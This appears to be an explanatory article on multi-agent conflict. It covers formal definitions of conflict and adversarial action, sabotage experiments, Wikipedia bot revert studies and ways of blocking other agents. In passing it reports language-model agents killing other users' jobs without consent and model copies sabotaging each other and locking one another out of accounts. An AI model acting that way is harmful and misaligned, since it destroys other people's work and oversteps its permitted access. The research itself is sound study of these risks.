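# How agents with conflicting goals harm one another: undoing work, blocking actions, giving false information and taking protected information

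## Conflicting goals, and the difference between competing and doing harm

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in one environment. An agent is a program, person or organisation that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Examples of multi-agent systems include drivers at a junction, firms in a market, robots in a warehouse and software assistants that book tables for their users. An owner who builds every agent in a system can design them to help one another whenever asked. Wooldridge calls such agents benevolent in the teaching slides *Working Together*, and contrasts them with self-interested agents, which represent different people or organisations and may further their own interests at the expense of others.

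Self-interested agents increasingly interact with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes companies whose software agents deal directly with those of customers, suppliers and strangers. No single company's controls cover all of these agents, and misaligned incentives create new kinds of failure.

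Agents with different goals will compete, and much of that competition is harmless or even useful. But they may also destroy one another's work, block one another from acting, lie, or take information that others withhold from them. The line between competing and doing harm is harder to draw than it looks.

### A couple with one car

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), a paper on how programs with different owners can strike deals, gives the example of a husband and wife who own one car and both have to get to work. The two spouses are agents. The husband's goal is to be at his workplace, and any state of the world in which he is there satisfies it, wherever the car ends up. The wife's goal is to be at her workplace. If each of them sent a software assistant to reserve the car, the assistants would be the agents and the spouses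 would be their principals. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for.

Utility measures how good an outcome is for one agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein calculate it as the worth of the goal, meaning the highest cost the agent would accept to reach it, minus the cost of the agent's own part in the plan. Suppose that getting to work is worth 10 to each spouse and that the drive costs 2. If he takes the car and she stays at home, his utility is 8 and hers is 0. If he drops her off on the way, the detour raises his cost to 4 and leaving early costs her 3, so their utilities are 6 and 7. The shared ride raises social welfare, the sum of all the agents' utilities, from 8 to 13, but each spouse would still prefer to have the car alone, for a utility of 8.

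Zlotkin and Rosenschein define agents as being in conflict when every joint plan that would achieve all their goals leaves at least one agent with a utility below zero, or when no such plan exists. The goals may contradict each other, as when two spouses each want the car outside their own office at noon. In other cases, some state of the world would satisfy both goals, but no available sequence of actions leads to it. A plan may also exist but require more work than the agents are willing to do.

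Cost alone can therefore create a conflict. For two agents that have the same abilities and can draw lots for the roles, Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that an acceptable plan exists exactly when, for some joint plan, the combined worth of the two goals is at least the total cost and the smaller worth is at least the cost of the cheaper role. In one of their examples, two agents each want to stack a block in a particular slot. Acting alone, each would do this in two operations, using the other's block as a base. Achieving both goals takes eight operations, six in one role and two in the other. If each agent's goal is worth 2 to it, the agents are in conflict, even though some arrangement of the blocks would satisfy both. If the goals are worth 3 to one agent and 6 to the other, their combined worth exceeds the cost by one and a deal exists. Whether agents are in conflict thus depends on how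 much they value their goals as well as on what the goals are, which is one reason to lie in a negotiation.

Agents in conflict usually still share some interests. Another pair in the same paper want one block moved to different places, but both also want two other blocks swapped. The whole goal is worth 12 to each and costs 10 to achieve alone. If they toss a coin at the outset and the winner does all the work, each expects ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. If they first do the swap together, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss the coin, the winner spends 2 more and ends with 8, the loser ends with −2, and each expects 3. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein print 4, which leaves out what the loser spent on the swap; their own general formula gives 3.)

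Such mixtures of shared and opposing goals seem to be normal. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025) hold that agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed in the vast majority of real strategic interactions. However, they use "conflict" to mean an outcome that is not Pareto optimal, rather than a clash of goals. In such an outcome, some agent could have done better without another doing worse. Conflicting goals need not lead to this, since a coin toss can settle the matter peacefully. Agents may also fight even where a deal would have served them both, for reasons that belong with the escalation of conflicts.

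### Cooperative, competitive and adversarial actions

Agents whose goals conflict can respond in very different ways. Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička (2005) set out to classify these responses in *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*. The definitions of an adversary they found in computer science were mutually exclusive. One covered players with opposite goals, and another covered entities whose goals no utility function can describe. So they turned to the study of war and crime. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that war is inefficient in hindsight, because the states could have negotiated the same result and avoided the losses from fighting. In the economist Gary Becker's analysis of crime, the criminal gains less than society loses.

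Their model is a game of one round. Agent A picks an action *a*, the other agents pick theirs, and the outcome gives A the utility u_A(a) and the group the social welfare u(a). A's action is cooperative if no other action open to A would give higher social welfare. It is competitive if it gives A the most among the actions that do not lower social welfare, and self-interested if it gives A the most of all, whatever happens to the total. It is adversarial if A had some alternative *a′* such that

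u(a) ≪ u(a′) and u_A(a) ≲ u_A(a′).

An action by A is adversarial if it leaves the group with much less than an alternative would have, while A does worse or at best a little better. It is rationally adversarial if it is in A's interest and irrationally adversarial if it is not. An agent with no alternative cannot act adversarially.

Suppose that A and B each have 10 if A leaves things as they are, and that A has exactly one other action. Its class depends on where it leads:

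| Outcome (A, B) | Change for A | Change in total | Class of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 14) | −1 | +3 | cooperative |
| (12, 8) | +2 | 0 | competitive and self-interested |
| (11, 2) | +1 | −7 | rationally adversarial |
| (9, 2) | −1 | −9 | irrationally adversarial |
| (15, 2) | +5 | −3 | self-interested, and perhaps nothing more |

The move to (12, 8) is competition, because A takes a larger share of the same total of 20. In the move to (11, 2), A gains 1, B loses 8 and the group loses 7. If the two can bargain and make payments, this loss is avoidable, because B could pay A 2 not to make the move, and both would prefer the resulting (12, 8) to (11, 2). Rehák and colleagues conclude more generally that when agents can negotiate and transfer utility, the outcome of a rationally adversarial action is never Pareto optimal. If they can't do this, B has no way to pay A not to make the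 move.

How an action is classified also depends on which other options are available. If A can choose among (10, 10), (12, 8) and (11, 2), choosing (11, 2) is no longer self-interested, because A would get 12 instead of 11 by choosing (12, 8). The same harmful act therefore goes from rational to irrational.

### Where the definition gives way

The signs ≪ and ≲ have no numerical thresholds, which makes the theft in the bottom row of the table hard to classify. A gains 5 and B loses 8, so the total falls from 20 to 17. The theft is not competitive, because the total falls. It is probably not adversarial either, because it is unclear whether 17 is "much less" than 20, and a gain of 5 on top of 10 is hardly small. This is odd, because the theft is clearly harmful by Becker's criterion, as the thief gains less than the victim loses.

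Rehák and colleagues argue that a fall in a group's social welfare implies that some agent has behaved adversarially. The same gap undermines this claim, because their proof considers only cooperative, competitive and adversarial actions and omits merely self-interested ones, such as the theft.

Theft in which nothing is lost is an even harder case for the classification. If A takes 2 from B this way, the outcome is (12, 8), the same as if A had outbid B for a contract. The classification is based only on outcomes, so it doesn't account for ownership or consent.

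Experiments with software agents show that the omission matters in practice. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 simulated researchers an agent that ran on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run; agents on Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and those on Claude Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. This is a correlation, and another language model judged whether the owners had consented, with no human checking its judgments. Still, if killing a low-value job frees the budget for a high-value one, the act is cooperative by the 2005 definition, though the user who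 lost the job will not see it that way.

Adding u_A to u_B makes sense only if a unit of A's utility counts for as much as a unit of B's. Zlotkin and Rosenschein list among their simplifications that the designers have some means of converting all utilities into common units. Rehák and colleagues need the same assumption. If B's utility is measured in units ten times as large, (10, 10) and (11, 2) become (10, 1) and (11, 0.2). The total now rises from 11 to 11.2, so the same change counts as cooperation instead of harm. Agents that deal in money or machine time have a common unit, but it is less clear what unit could measure both a husband's morning and a wife's.

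The definition also lacks a baseline. It compares what A did with anything A could have done, so a failure to help may count as harm. Suppose A and B each have 10, and A could raise B to 18 without losing anything. If A does nothing, the total is 20 instead of a possible 28, and the definition classes A's inaction as adversarial. Later work on the concept of harm adds a baseline. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) includes a default utility in its formal model, against which the affected person's outcome is judged. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) applies the idea to tipping. If custom sets the default at 20 per cent, a diner who leaves that much does not harm the waiter, even if she could have given more.

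Measuring harm against a default has its own problems. In an example from *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Alice robs Bob of a sum of money and Eve gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with what he had at the start, which is his default, so a test against the default shows no harm. A measure of the effect of Alice's action alone shows harm equal to the whole sum, which is surely the answer Bob would give.

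### Harm without intent, and disputes over the cause

An agent can do a lot of damage without meaning to. Rehák and colleagues call an adversarial action intentional if the agent knows, given what it expects the others to do, that an alternative would spare the group a large loss and leave the agent itself little or no worse off. This definition doesn't require malice. They class every other adversarial action as unintentional and attribute such actions to limited knowledge or computing power, noise, and a lack of shared norms. MaineSAIL's *Dealing with “Miscreant Agents”*, a project description from the University of Maine, likewise counts an agent as a miscreant when it puts its own interests before the group's, even if it doesn't aim to hurt anyone.

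Hammond and colleagues describe an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little convenience, but other diners can't get a table and the restaurants are left with empty ones. The harm is unintentional unless the assistant has some estimate of how much the empty tables harm other people. Even an agent that means to help can obstruct others. Rehák and colleagues describe one that joins a coalition to which it brings a small benefit, and so shuts out a second agent that would have brought a larger one.

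Agents may disagree on who caused a loss, and sometimes each has a good argument. Suppose that two agents share a machine that can run only one large job at a time. If both submit at once, the machine crashes and both get 0. If one waits, the agent that goes first gets 10 and the one that waits gets 9. Both submit. Given what B did, A could have waited, which would have given A 9 and B 10, so A's action was adversarial. By the same reasoning, so was B's. If each expected the other to wait, neither was intentionally adversarial. A simple rule about who goes first would have prevented the crash. Under the 2005 definitions, an agent that has ever taken an adversarial action, intentionally or not, is an adversarial agent, although Rehák and colleagues allow for a version with a time limit.

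Real cases are harder to judge because agents cannot see one another's utilities. Rehák and colleagues count expected future gains, including the goodwill of partners, as part of utility, so an agent that seems to hurt others for nothing may be seeking greater relative power later. An agent that gives up a good arrangement to steer the group towards a better one may look like a saboteur to those who do not foresee the better one. Blame is hard to assign even with a complete record. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of failures in groups of language-model agents, reports that identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step is often subtle and takes people considerable effort.

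Agents tend to judge a conflict less accurately while they are involved in it. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one model each had to translate the same shared program into a different programming language, without knowing at first that the others existed. All the models that Anthropic tested soon took the other copies' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. The copies were in fact obstructing one another, but at first this was because their instructions were incompatible, not out of hostility.

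### The forms that harm takes

Agents can harm one another in several ways, each of which removes something that cooperation needs. Undoing reverses or destroys a result that another agent has already achieved, and where it is common, no agent can count on finished work staying finished. Blocking makes an action unavailable or useless to another agent before it is taken, which removes options that a joint plan may depend on. An agent that lies about its identity, for instance by passing for several agents at once, leaves the group unable to count votes, shares or independent opinions. False data make the facts that agents gather by pooling their observations unreliable. False claims about the environment or an agent's own goals distort which plan the group chooses and how it divides the burdens. False claims about other agents corrupt reputations, which are often the only guide to whom to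 deal with. An agent that takes protected information makes it risky for the others to confide in anyone, including partners who need to know.

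## Undoing what another agent has achieved

An agent can undo another's work without meaning to. Most actions change several things at once, and one of those changes may remove something another agent has achieved and still needs. Researchers in AI planning, the field that builds programs to work out sequences of actions, have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly within a single agent's plans.

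### When one step deletes what another needs

A planner describes an action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before the agent can carry it out, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A problem arises when an effect of one step makes a precondition of another step false.

Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, works through a well-known puzzle in which pursuing either half of a goal on its own gets in the way of the other half. Block C sits on block A, and A and block B stand on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move only one block at a time, and the block must have nothing on top of it. If the robot starts by putting B on C, it cannot move A, because C and B are on top of it. If it starts by moving C off A and putting A on B, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C.

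Chapman's program, TWEAK, solves the puzzle by leaving the order of the steps open for as long as it can. It begins with two steps, "put A on B" and "put B on C". Putting A on B deletes the fact that B is clear, which the other step needs, so TWEAK requires B to move first. A must also be clear before it can move, so the program adds a step that moves C to the table, which has to happen before B covers C. The only order left is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

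Chapman calls a step that threatens a needed fact a clobberer, and a step that restores the fact in time a white knight. A plan guarantees a fact at a given point if something earlier establishes it and if, for every step that might delete it in between, another step restores it before that point. A temporary deletion therefore does no harm if the fact holds again when a step needs it. A computer can run this test quickly, even on a plan whose steps could go in a huge number of orders. Chapman thought a computer could also quickly answer the weaker question of whether the fact *might* hold, but *On the Nature and Role of Modal Truth Criteria in Planning* shows that this question is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

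An agent pursuing several goals at once needs similar protection. In *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003) give such an agent a summary of what each goal requires and what pursuing it will change. The agent can then delay a step that would remove a condition another goal still depends on. In the worst case, the summaries grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans. Many platforms for building agents had no such check, and Winikoff calls them "surprisingly naive" about how goals interact in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*.

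All these methods rely on one planner that knows every step and can move any of them. Suppose one agent closes a road for two hours to resurface it, and another needs the road open for one hour to make deliveries. A single planner in charge of both would schedule the deliveries first. If the agents belong to different principals, the delivery agent may not know about the roadworks, or may know but have no reason to wait. When it finds that a precondition of its plan no longer holds, it restores the precondition by moving the barriers. That step is a white knight in its own plan and a clobberer in the other agent's.

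Reordering also doesn't help if each agent wants its own condition to hold permanently. If one wants the road always closed and the other wants it always open, no order of steps satisfies both, and each agent gets its way only until the other acts again.

### Why changing it back always pays

Two agents might share a setting, such as the temperature of a room, but want different values for it. In each round, the agent that prefers the current value gets a benefit of 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the benefit arrives, the agent that dislikes the current value can change it, which reduces its own payoff by 1. It then gets 3 − 1 = 2 for that round instead of 0, even if it knows that the other agent will change the setting back in the next round.

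If both agents follow this reasoning, the setting changes every round, and each agent gets 2 in one round and 0 in the next. Together they get 2 a round when they could have had 3, so they waste 1 a round. If they took turns of ten rounds each, the setting would change only once every ten rounds, and they would waste 0.1 a round.

| Pattern | A's average per round | B's average per round | Total | Waste |
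|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's value stays in force | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A change every round | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Turns of ten rounds | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

A single change resembles the theft that was hard to place in the 2005 classification of harmful actions. The agent that makes the change gains 2 and the other loses 3, so the change is self-interested but not clearly adversarial. Changing the setting every round fits "adversarial" better, at least if the other agent would have been willing to take turns. Compared with taking turns of ten rounds, the group loses 0.9 a round and the agent itself loses 0.45.

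Agents nevertheless find it hard to keep to turns. Suppose B's turn has just begun and A breaks the arrangement in the second round, after which both go back to changing the setting whenever they can. Over the remaining nine rounds of B's turn, A gets 10 instead of 0. A loses by this only in the next ten rounds, which would have been its own turn. After all nineteen rounds it has 20, but it would have had 29 if it had waited. An agent that doubts whether its turn will ever come does better to change the setting now. Shorter turns require less patience but waste more, 0.5 a round when each turn lasts two rounds.

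If the agents can pay each other, they can avoid the waste altogether. B could keep its preferred value in place and give A 1.5 each round, which would leave both slightly better off than taking turns of ten rounds.

The loss is larger when the result took a long time to build. Suppose that B can build a workshop at a cost of 12, and that it is worth 8 a round to B while it stands. The site is worth 3 a round to A when empty, and A can clear it at a cost of 1. If B expects the workshop to last only one round, rebuilding it would bring B 8 − 12 = −4, so B gives up. The group then gets 3 a round from the site instead of 8. A prevails because clearing the site costs less than rebuilding the workshop, even though the workshop was worth more. A log of the site would then show no conflict, because B no longer builds anything for A to undo.

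### Sabotage for a prize, and destruction without one

An agent may destroy another's work because it is in the way, as when A clears B's workshop. In a contest, an agent may also gain from spoiling work that is not in its way. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) analysed firms that pay workers according to how their output compares with their colleagues'. A worker in such a firm can get ahead by producing more or by making a colleague produce less.

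Suppose two salespeople compete for a bonus of 10, and each sale one gains relative to the other raises her chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Making a sale or ruining one of her rival's is then worth 0.5 to her. If she values the effort of making a sale at 0.3 and of ruining one at 0.4, both are worth doing. The same is true for her rival. If each ruins one of the other's sales, neither's chance of winning changes, but the firm loses two sales.

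With a bonus of 7, increasing a lead by one sale is worth 0.35, so workers still gain from working but no longer gain from sabotage. With a bonus of 5, they gain from neither. This trade-off is behind Lazear's main result, that it is efficient to narrow pay differences somewhat among workers whom the firm compares with one another. Reducing the bonus can stop sabotage without stopping work in this example because sabotage costs more than work. If ruining a sale cost less than making one, any bonus large enough to encourage work would also encourage sabotage.

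Sabotage is hard to observe in real firms because people hide it, so economists have studied it in the laboratory. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009), participants competed in repeated contests in which they could both work and damage their rivals' results. They worked harder and sabotaged more when the gap between the prizes was wider, as Lazear's theory predicts. They did less damage when the experimenters' instructions called it "sabotage". Communication also reduced sabotage in groups where those who set the prizes and those who competed for them agreed on nearly equal prizes and higher output.

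Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had participants do real work and measured their quality-adjusted output. They compared payment per piece with a contest, and varied whether participants could undercut one another, for example by assessing one another's work unfairly. The contest raised effort only when participants could not undercut one another. A prize meant to increase output may therefore fail to do so if rivals can spoil or mark down one another's work.

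People will also pay to destroy what others have when there is no prize to win. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested this with real cash. Groups of four began with nearly equal sums and played a computerised gambling game, during which two of the four received extra money and everyone knew it (Reason, 2002). Participants could then "burn" one another's money anonymously, but only by giving up some of their own. According to innovations-report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62 per cent did so, and they destroyed half of all the money earned in the laboratory. Zizzo and Oswald found that raising the price of burning by a tenth usually reduced burning by less than a tenth, and that richer players lost more than poorer ones.

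*Fear the Evil Eye* reports a related experiment by Zizzo in which a smaller share was destroyed. Only one person's decisions took effect, and that person was picked at random afterwards. Almost half of the participants chose to burn money, and their decisions would have removed about 23 per cent of the others' earnings. The share may have been smaller partly because only one person's decisions counted. If three people each burn 23 per cent of what a fourth has left, together they destroy 54 per cent of the fourth person's original earnings.

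Burning is irrationally adversarial if only money counts, because the burner and the victim both end up poorer. However, the burners may have wanted something other than money. Three out of four participants in Zizzo's experiment seemed to care about levelling the ranking of rich and poor, and in the 2001 experiment some of the money that people burned had been an unearned gift to its owners. If utility includes a dislike of being behind, burning may be rational. Anonymity probably also encouraged burning, since nobody could retaliate against a particular burner. The experiments show that many people will destroy others' gains under these conditions, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens where people know one another and expect to meet again.

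### The dispute over Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, which makes it an unusually good place to count how often software agents undo one another's work. Its bots are programs that edit pages automatically, for example to repair links, check spelling or remove vandalism. A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page, undoing all later edits.

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (*Even good bots fight*, 2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They identified 1,549 bots and linked each to its owner. On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the ten years, while a human editor reverted other humans an average of 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. Among pairs that had exchanged more than five reverts, bots were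 also more likely than humans to reciprocate. About a month typically passed between bots' reverts, so an exchange could go on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate may end up in continuous disagreement. They attributed this to the bots' owners having no formal way to coordinate.

Tsvetkova and colleagues note that bots make far more edits than people and that, despite the figures of 105 and 3, reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits. Most of the bots' reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. In 2013, many editions moved these links to a central database called Wikidata, and the researchers believed that the conflict had ended by the time they published.

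The main objection to the study is that a revert is not necessarily a sign of conflict. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) collected 924,945 reverts of one bot by another in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, 561,936 of them in articles. They looked up what the bots were doing in individual cases and found that most of the reverts were routine maintenance.

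Xqbot and DarknessBot, for example, were doing the same job, though the press had presented them as enemies. Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States has many alternative titles, each of which forwards readers to the current one. In February 2009, an editor put spaces around the dash in the title. One of the alternative titles now forwarded readers to another forwarding page, so Xqbot pointed it straight at the new title. Later that year, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot, which ran the same code, pointed the alternative title back to where it had been before. The database shows one bot undoing another's edit, but any disagreement was between people with different views on spaces.

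Other reverts completed a planned sequence. For example, when an administrator locks a page, one bot adds a notice and another removes it when the lock expires. The largest case was a clean-up in March 2013, when a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots on English Wikipedia because the move to Wikidata had made the old links redundant. Its operator had first asked for permission and set out when and where the bot would run.

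To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker used more than 60 search patterns to sort the reverts by the short summaries that bots leave with their edits. They checked random samples from each category by comparing the text before and after the edit. Repairs to forwarding pages and to links between languages made up 95.8 per cent of the reverts in articles. Another 3.5 per cent fell into categories that might contain conflict: known conflicts, summaries with the word "revert", and reverts they could not classify. From this they judged that at most 4 per cent of the reverts in articles were real conflict. They then kept only the suspicious reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit and belonged to a series of more than one between the same bots on the same page. That left 3,007, or about 0.5 per cent.

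The two studies differ on how often bots revert each other in return, largely because they counted differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles and found frequent reciprocation. Geiger and Halfaker followed each pair on a single page and found that 93.9 per cent of reverts in articles drew no revert in return. Two link-repairing bots may undo each other's edits hundreds of times across hundreds of pages without going back and forth on any one page. The count by page is therefore the better measure of whether bots contest an article's content.

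Geiger and Halfaker's estimate also has weaknesses. It relies on summaries that the bots' developers wrote in advance, and these can be wrong. A bot called CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references whose web pages had disappeared. Because of a bug, it removed parts of the references, but it still described these edits in its summaries as "rescuing" sources. Unlike the earlier study, the estimate also covers the years of the great clean-up, which added many harmless reverts, so the share of real conflict between 2001 and 2010 may have been higher than 0.5 per cent. Even if it was several times higher, most reverts would still have been ordinary upkeep.

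The real conflicts found between bots seldom started with hostility. One bot, Mathbot, wrote links in a long form, and another, FrescoBot, shortened them every month or two. Mathbot's next daily update then restored the long form. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, for 41 reverts, although the developers had no fundamental disagreement. A developer fixed the problem once somebody pointed it out. In another case, a bug in CyberBot II brought it into conflict with AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references. The two reverted each other 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 times in all, although their developers agreed completely about what the references should look like.

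In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined four busy bots over three weeks in January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. AvicBot mostly reverted itself as it updated its own lists. RonBot had malfunctioned, and people were clearing up after it. When human editors reverted AnomieBOT's work in articles, they also reverted a human edit 93 per cent of the time. The bot had tidied up a contribution that another editor then removed, so its work was lost in a dispute between people.

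A reversal is therefore not hostile by itself. It may carry out a new decision, complete a planned sequence, repair a fault or be aimed at somebody else's work. Conflict is more likely when two agents repeatedly restore their own versions of the same thing and no new decision explains the changes. Speed is a weaker sign, since Mathbot and FrescoBot were in conflict even though their reversals came weeks apart. Even a cycle of reversals is not proof of intent, and an agent that assumes malice may start a real fight, as the copies of one model did in Anthropic's experiment with a shared program.

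### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is ownership, a rule that only one agent may change a given thing. In the shared-setting example, ownership stops the waste, but the owner gets 3 a round and the other agent gets nothing, unless they can trade. Ownership can also protect a less valuable use. In the *Worse Together* experiments, a strict rule against touching another user's job could have kept low-value jobs running in place of more valuable ones.

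Sometimes the agents can instead divide what they are fighting over. Mathbot was also in a more serious dispute, because it added links of a kind that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage and other bots kept replacing them. Its developer insisted that the links were useful to mathematics editors. Mathbot eventually followed the guidelines in the public lists and kept separate lists for the mathematics editors. This arrangement took almost no resources to run, but Geiger and Halfaker recount that dozens of people debated the matter for over two months and wrote 17,500 words before it was settled, and that some of the exchanges became personal.

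A lock gives an agent exclusive control of a resource for a limited time. Locks can order the actions of separate agents, much as reordering does for the steps of a single plan. The road crew locks the road, finishes the surface and releases the lock, and then the delivery agent uses the road. Other agents have to wait, sometimes indefinitely. If two agents each hold a lock that the other needs, neither can proceed, and an agent that crashes may leave its lock in place. A time limit on every lock deals with both problems, but a lock may then expire before the work is done. A selfish agent can also use locks to block others.

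Rules can slow changes down without giving anyone exclusive control. Wikipedia usually requires its bots to leave ten seconds between edits, or five if they are removing vandalism, which limits the damage a faulty bot can do before somebody notices. A stricter limit can make trust unnecessary. If every change to the shared setting froze it for the next ten rounds, the agents would take turns of ten rounds whether or not they had agreed to. A higher penalty for each change, by contrast, can leave one agent in control. If the penalty were 4 instead of 1, an agent that expected an immediate reversal would lose 1 by changing the setting, so it would leave it alone. Whoever set it first would then keep control, and both agents would find it harder to correct a genuine mistake.

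Version history, a stored copy of every earlier state, protects work that took a long time. Suppose that B's workshop were a computer file that B could restore for 1 instead of rebuilding it for 12. B would then get 8 − 1 = 7 even from a single round, so it would no longer give up. But A would still clear the site whenever it could, for a gain of 2. B's restoring and A's clearing would alternate, and the group would average 4.5 a round, which is more than the 3 it gets when B abandons the site but much less than the 8 it gets from an undisturbed workshop. Version history also can't recover things that have no stored copy, such as money already spent or a message already sent.

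Requiring approval before agents act can catch incompatible tasks before they conflict. On English Wikipedia, a bot may edit articles only after a committee, the Bot Approvals Group, has approved its specific task. Its operator must answer complaints or risk losing the approval. The group approved Addbot's clean-up within two days. Any administrator can also block a bot that malfunctions or exceeds its task. Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and settled every conflict between bots that Geiger and Halfaker found, although the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot took them more than two years.

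But approving a task does not ensure that the code carries it out correctly. CyberBot II had approval for the same repair that its bug turned into damage. The procedure also takes up volunteers' time. They can review a well-defined task that will run for weeks, but not every action of an agent that chooses a new one every few seconds. For most small changes, a two-day wait would also be worse than an occasional reversal.

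## Blocking other agents' actions

If A wants to keep a site empty, as in the workshop example, it can clear the site every time B builds there, or it can put up a fence once to stop B from building at all. Blocking can take less effort than undoing, and it leaves no damaged work behind. The group loses whatever the blocked agent would have done, and often nobody knows what that was.

### Four ways to block

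Suppose that B delivers goods by van and A wants to keep B off a bridge.

| Way of blocking | At the bridge | On a shared computer | What ends the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a precondition | A raises the bridge | A switches off a service that B's program needs | Somebody restores the condition |
| Occupying a shared resource | A's lorries fill the lane | A's jobs fill every processor | A leaves |
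| Withdrawing permission | A cancels B's pass | A removes B's access rights | Somebody with authority restores them |
| Disabling the agent | A clamps B's van | A stops B's program | Somebody frees or restarts B |

If A raises the bridge, nobody can cross, including A. If A fills the lane with its own lorries, it can't use them elsewhere while the block lasts. Cancelling B's pass affects only B and takes no effort to maintain, but A needs control over the passes, rightfully or not. In Anthropic's experiment with a shared program, for instance, some copies of the model locked the others out of their accounts. Disabling B stops everything B does, including things that never concerned A, and B may no longer be able to object or offer a deal.

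### Counting the goals that remain

A simple way to measure a block is to count the goals that B can reach if A does nothing but cannot reach if A acts. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used a similar count to train an agent to help another whose goals it did not know. Their "discrete choice" is the number of states that the other agent can reach within a given number of steps. In one of their test grids, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch, so the other agent can reach fewer states if the helper steps off.

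Suppose three routes lead out of B's depot. On the bridge route, B reaches the market after one hour and the hospital after two. On the tunnel route, B reaches the hospital after three hours and the market after four. On the hill track, B reaches a quarry after two hours and a lake after three.

| A closes | B can reach within 3 hours | Goals lost | Goals lost if B has 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
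| nothing | market, hospital, quarry, lake | 0 | 0 |
| the bridge | hospital, quarry, lake | 1 | 0 |
| the tunnel | market, hospital, quarry, lake | 0 | 0 |
| the hill track | market, hospital | 2 | 2 |
| the bridge and the tunnel | quarry, lake | 2 | 2 |

The result depends on the time limit and on what else is closed. With a four-hour limit, closing only the bridge or only the tunnel doesn't prevent B from reaching any of its goals, but closing both prevents it from reaching two. If A closes one and a third agent closes the other, each can truthfully say that its closure alone would have been harmless.

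The measure's main weakness is that it counts options B would never use. If B delivers only to the market and the hospital, closing the hill track doesn't affect it, but the measure scores this as the most harmful single closure. The measure also ignores delays that still leave B enough time. Closing the bridge scores 0 when B has four hours, although it adds three hours to every trip to the market. Weighting each goal by its value to B, minus a penalty for the time needed to reach it, would correct both errors. If a delivery to the market is worth 10 and each hour of driving subtracts 1, closing the bridge lowers B's utility from 9 to 6. But A would need to know B's goals to calculate this, and B has a reason to exaggerate their value.

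The plain count doesn't require that knowledge, and it still works if B finds a customer at the quarry next month. Franzmeyer and colleagues also cite theoretical results that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open are better for most possible goals. But they found cases in which a helper that maximised the other agent's options served it badly.

A count of reachable states can also miss a loss of control. Suppose B takes a lift in a building with four floors. If B's button decides where the lift goes, B can reach all four. If the buttons don't work and the lift stops at a random floor, B may still end up on any of them, so the count doesn't change. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much information an agent's actions give about where it will end up. In the lift, this falls from 2 bits, enough to pick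 one floor out of four, to 0 when the buttons stop working.

### Removing a rival in the Gathering game

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied whether agents would learn to disable a rival without being told to. In the paper's Gathering game, two agents share a grid where apples grow. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, and a new apple appears in the same place after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

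Each agent had its own small neural network and learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out, and measured how often the agents fired while both agents were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and removals were long.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, two agents share the apples equally, and A has to stop picking for 10 steps to remove B. Unpicked apples go to waste.

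| Apples growing per step | Steps B is away | A's net gain | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | +3.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 25 | +0.25 | −7 |
| 1 | 25 | −5 | −17.5 |

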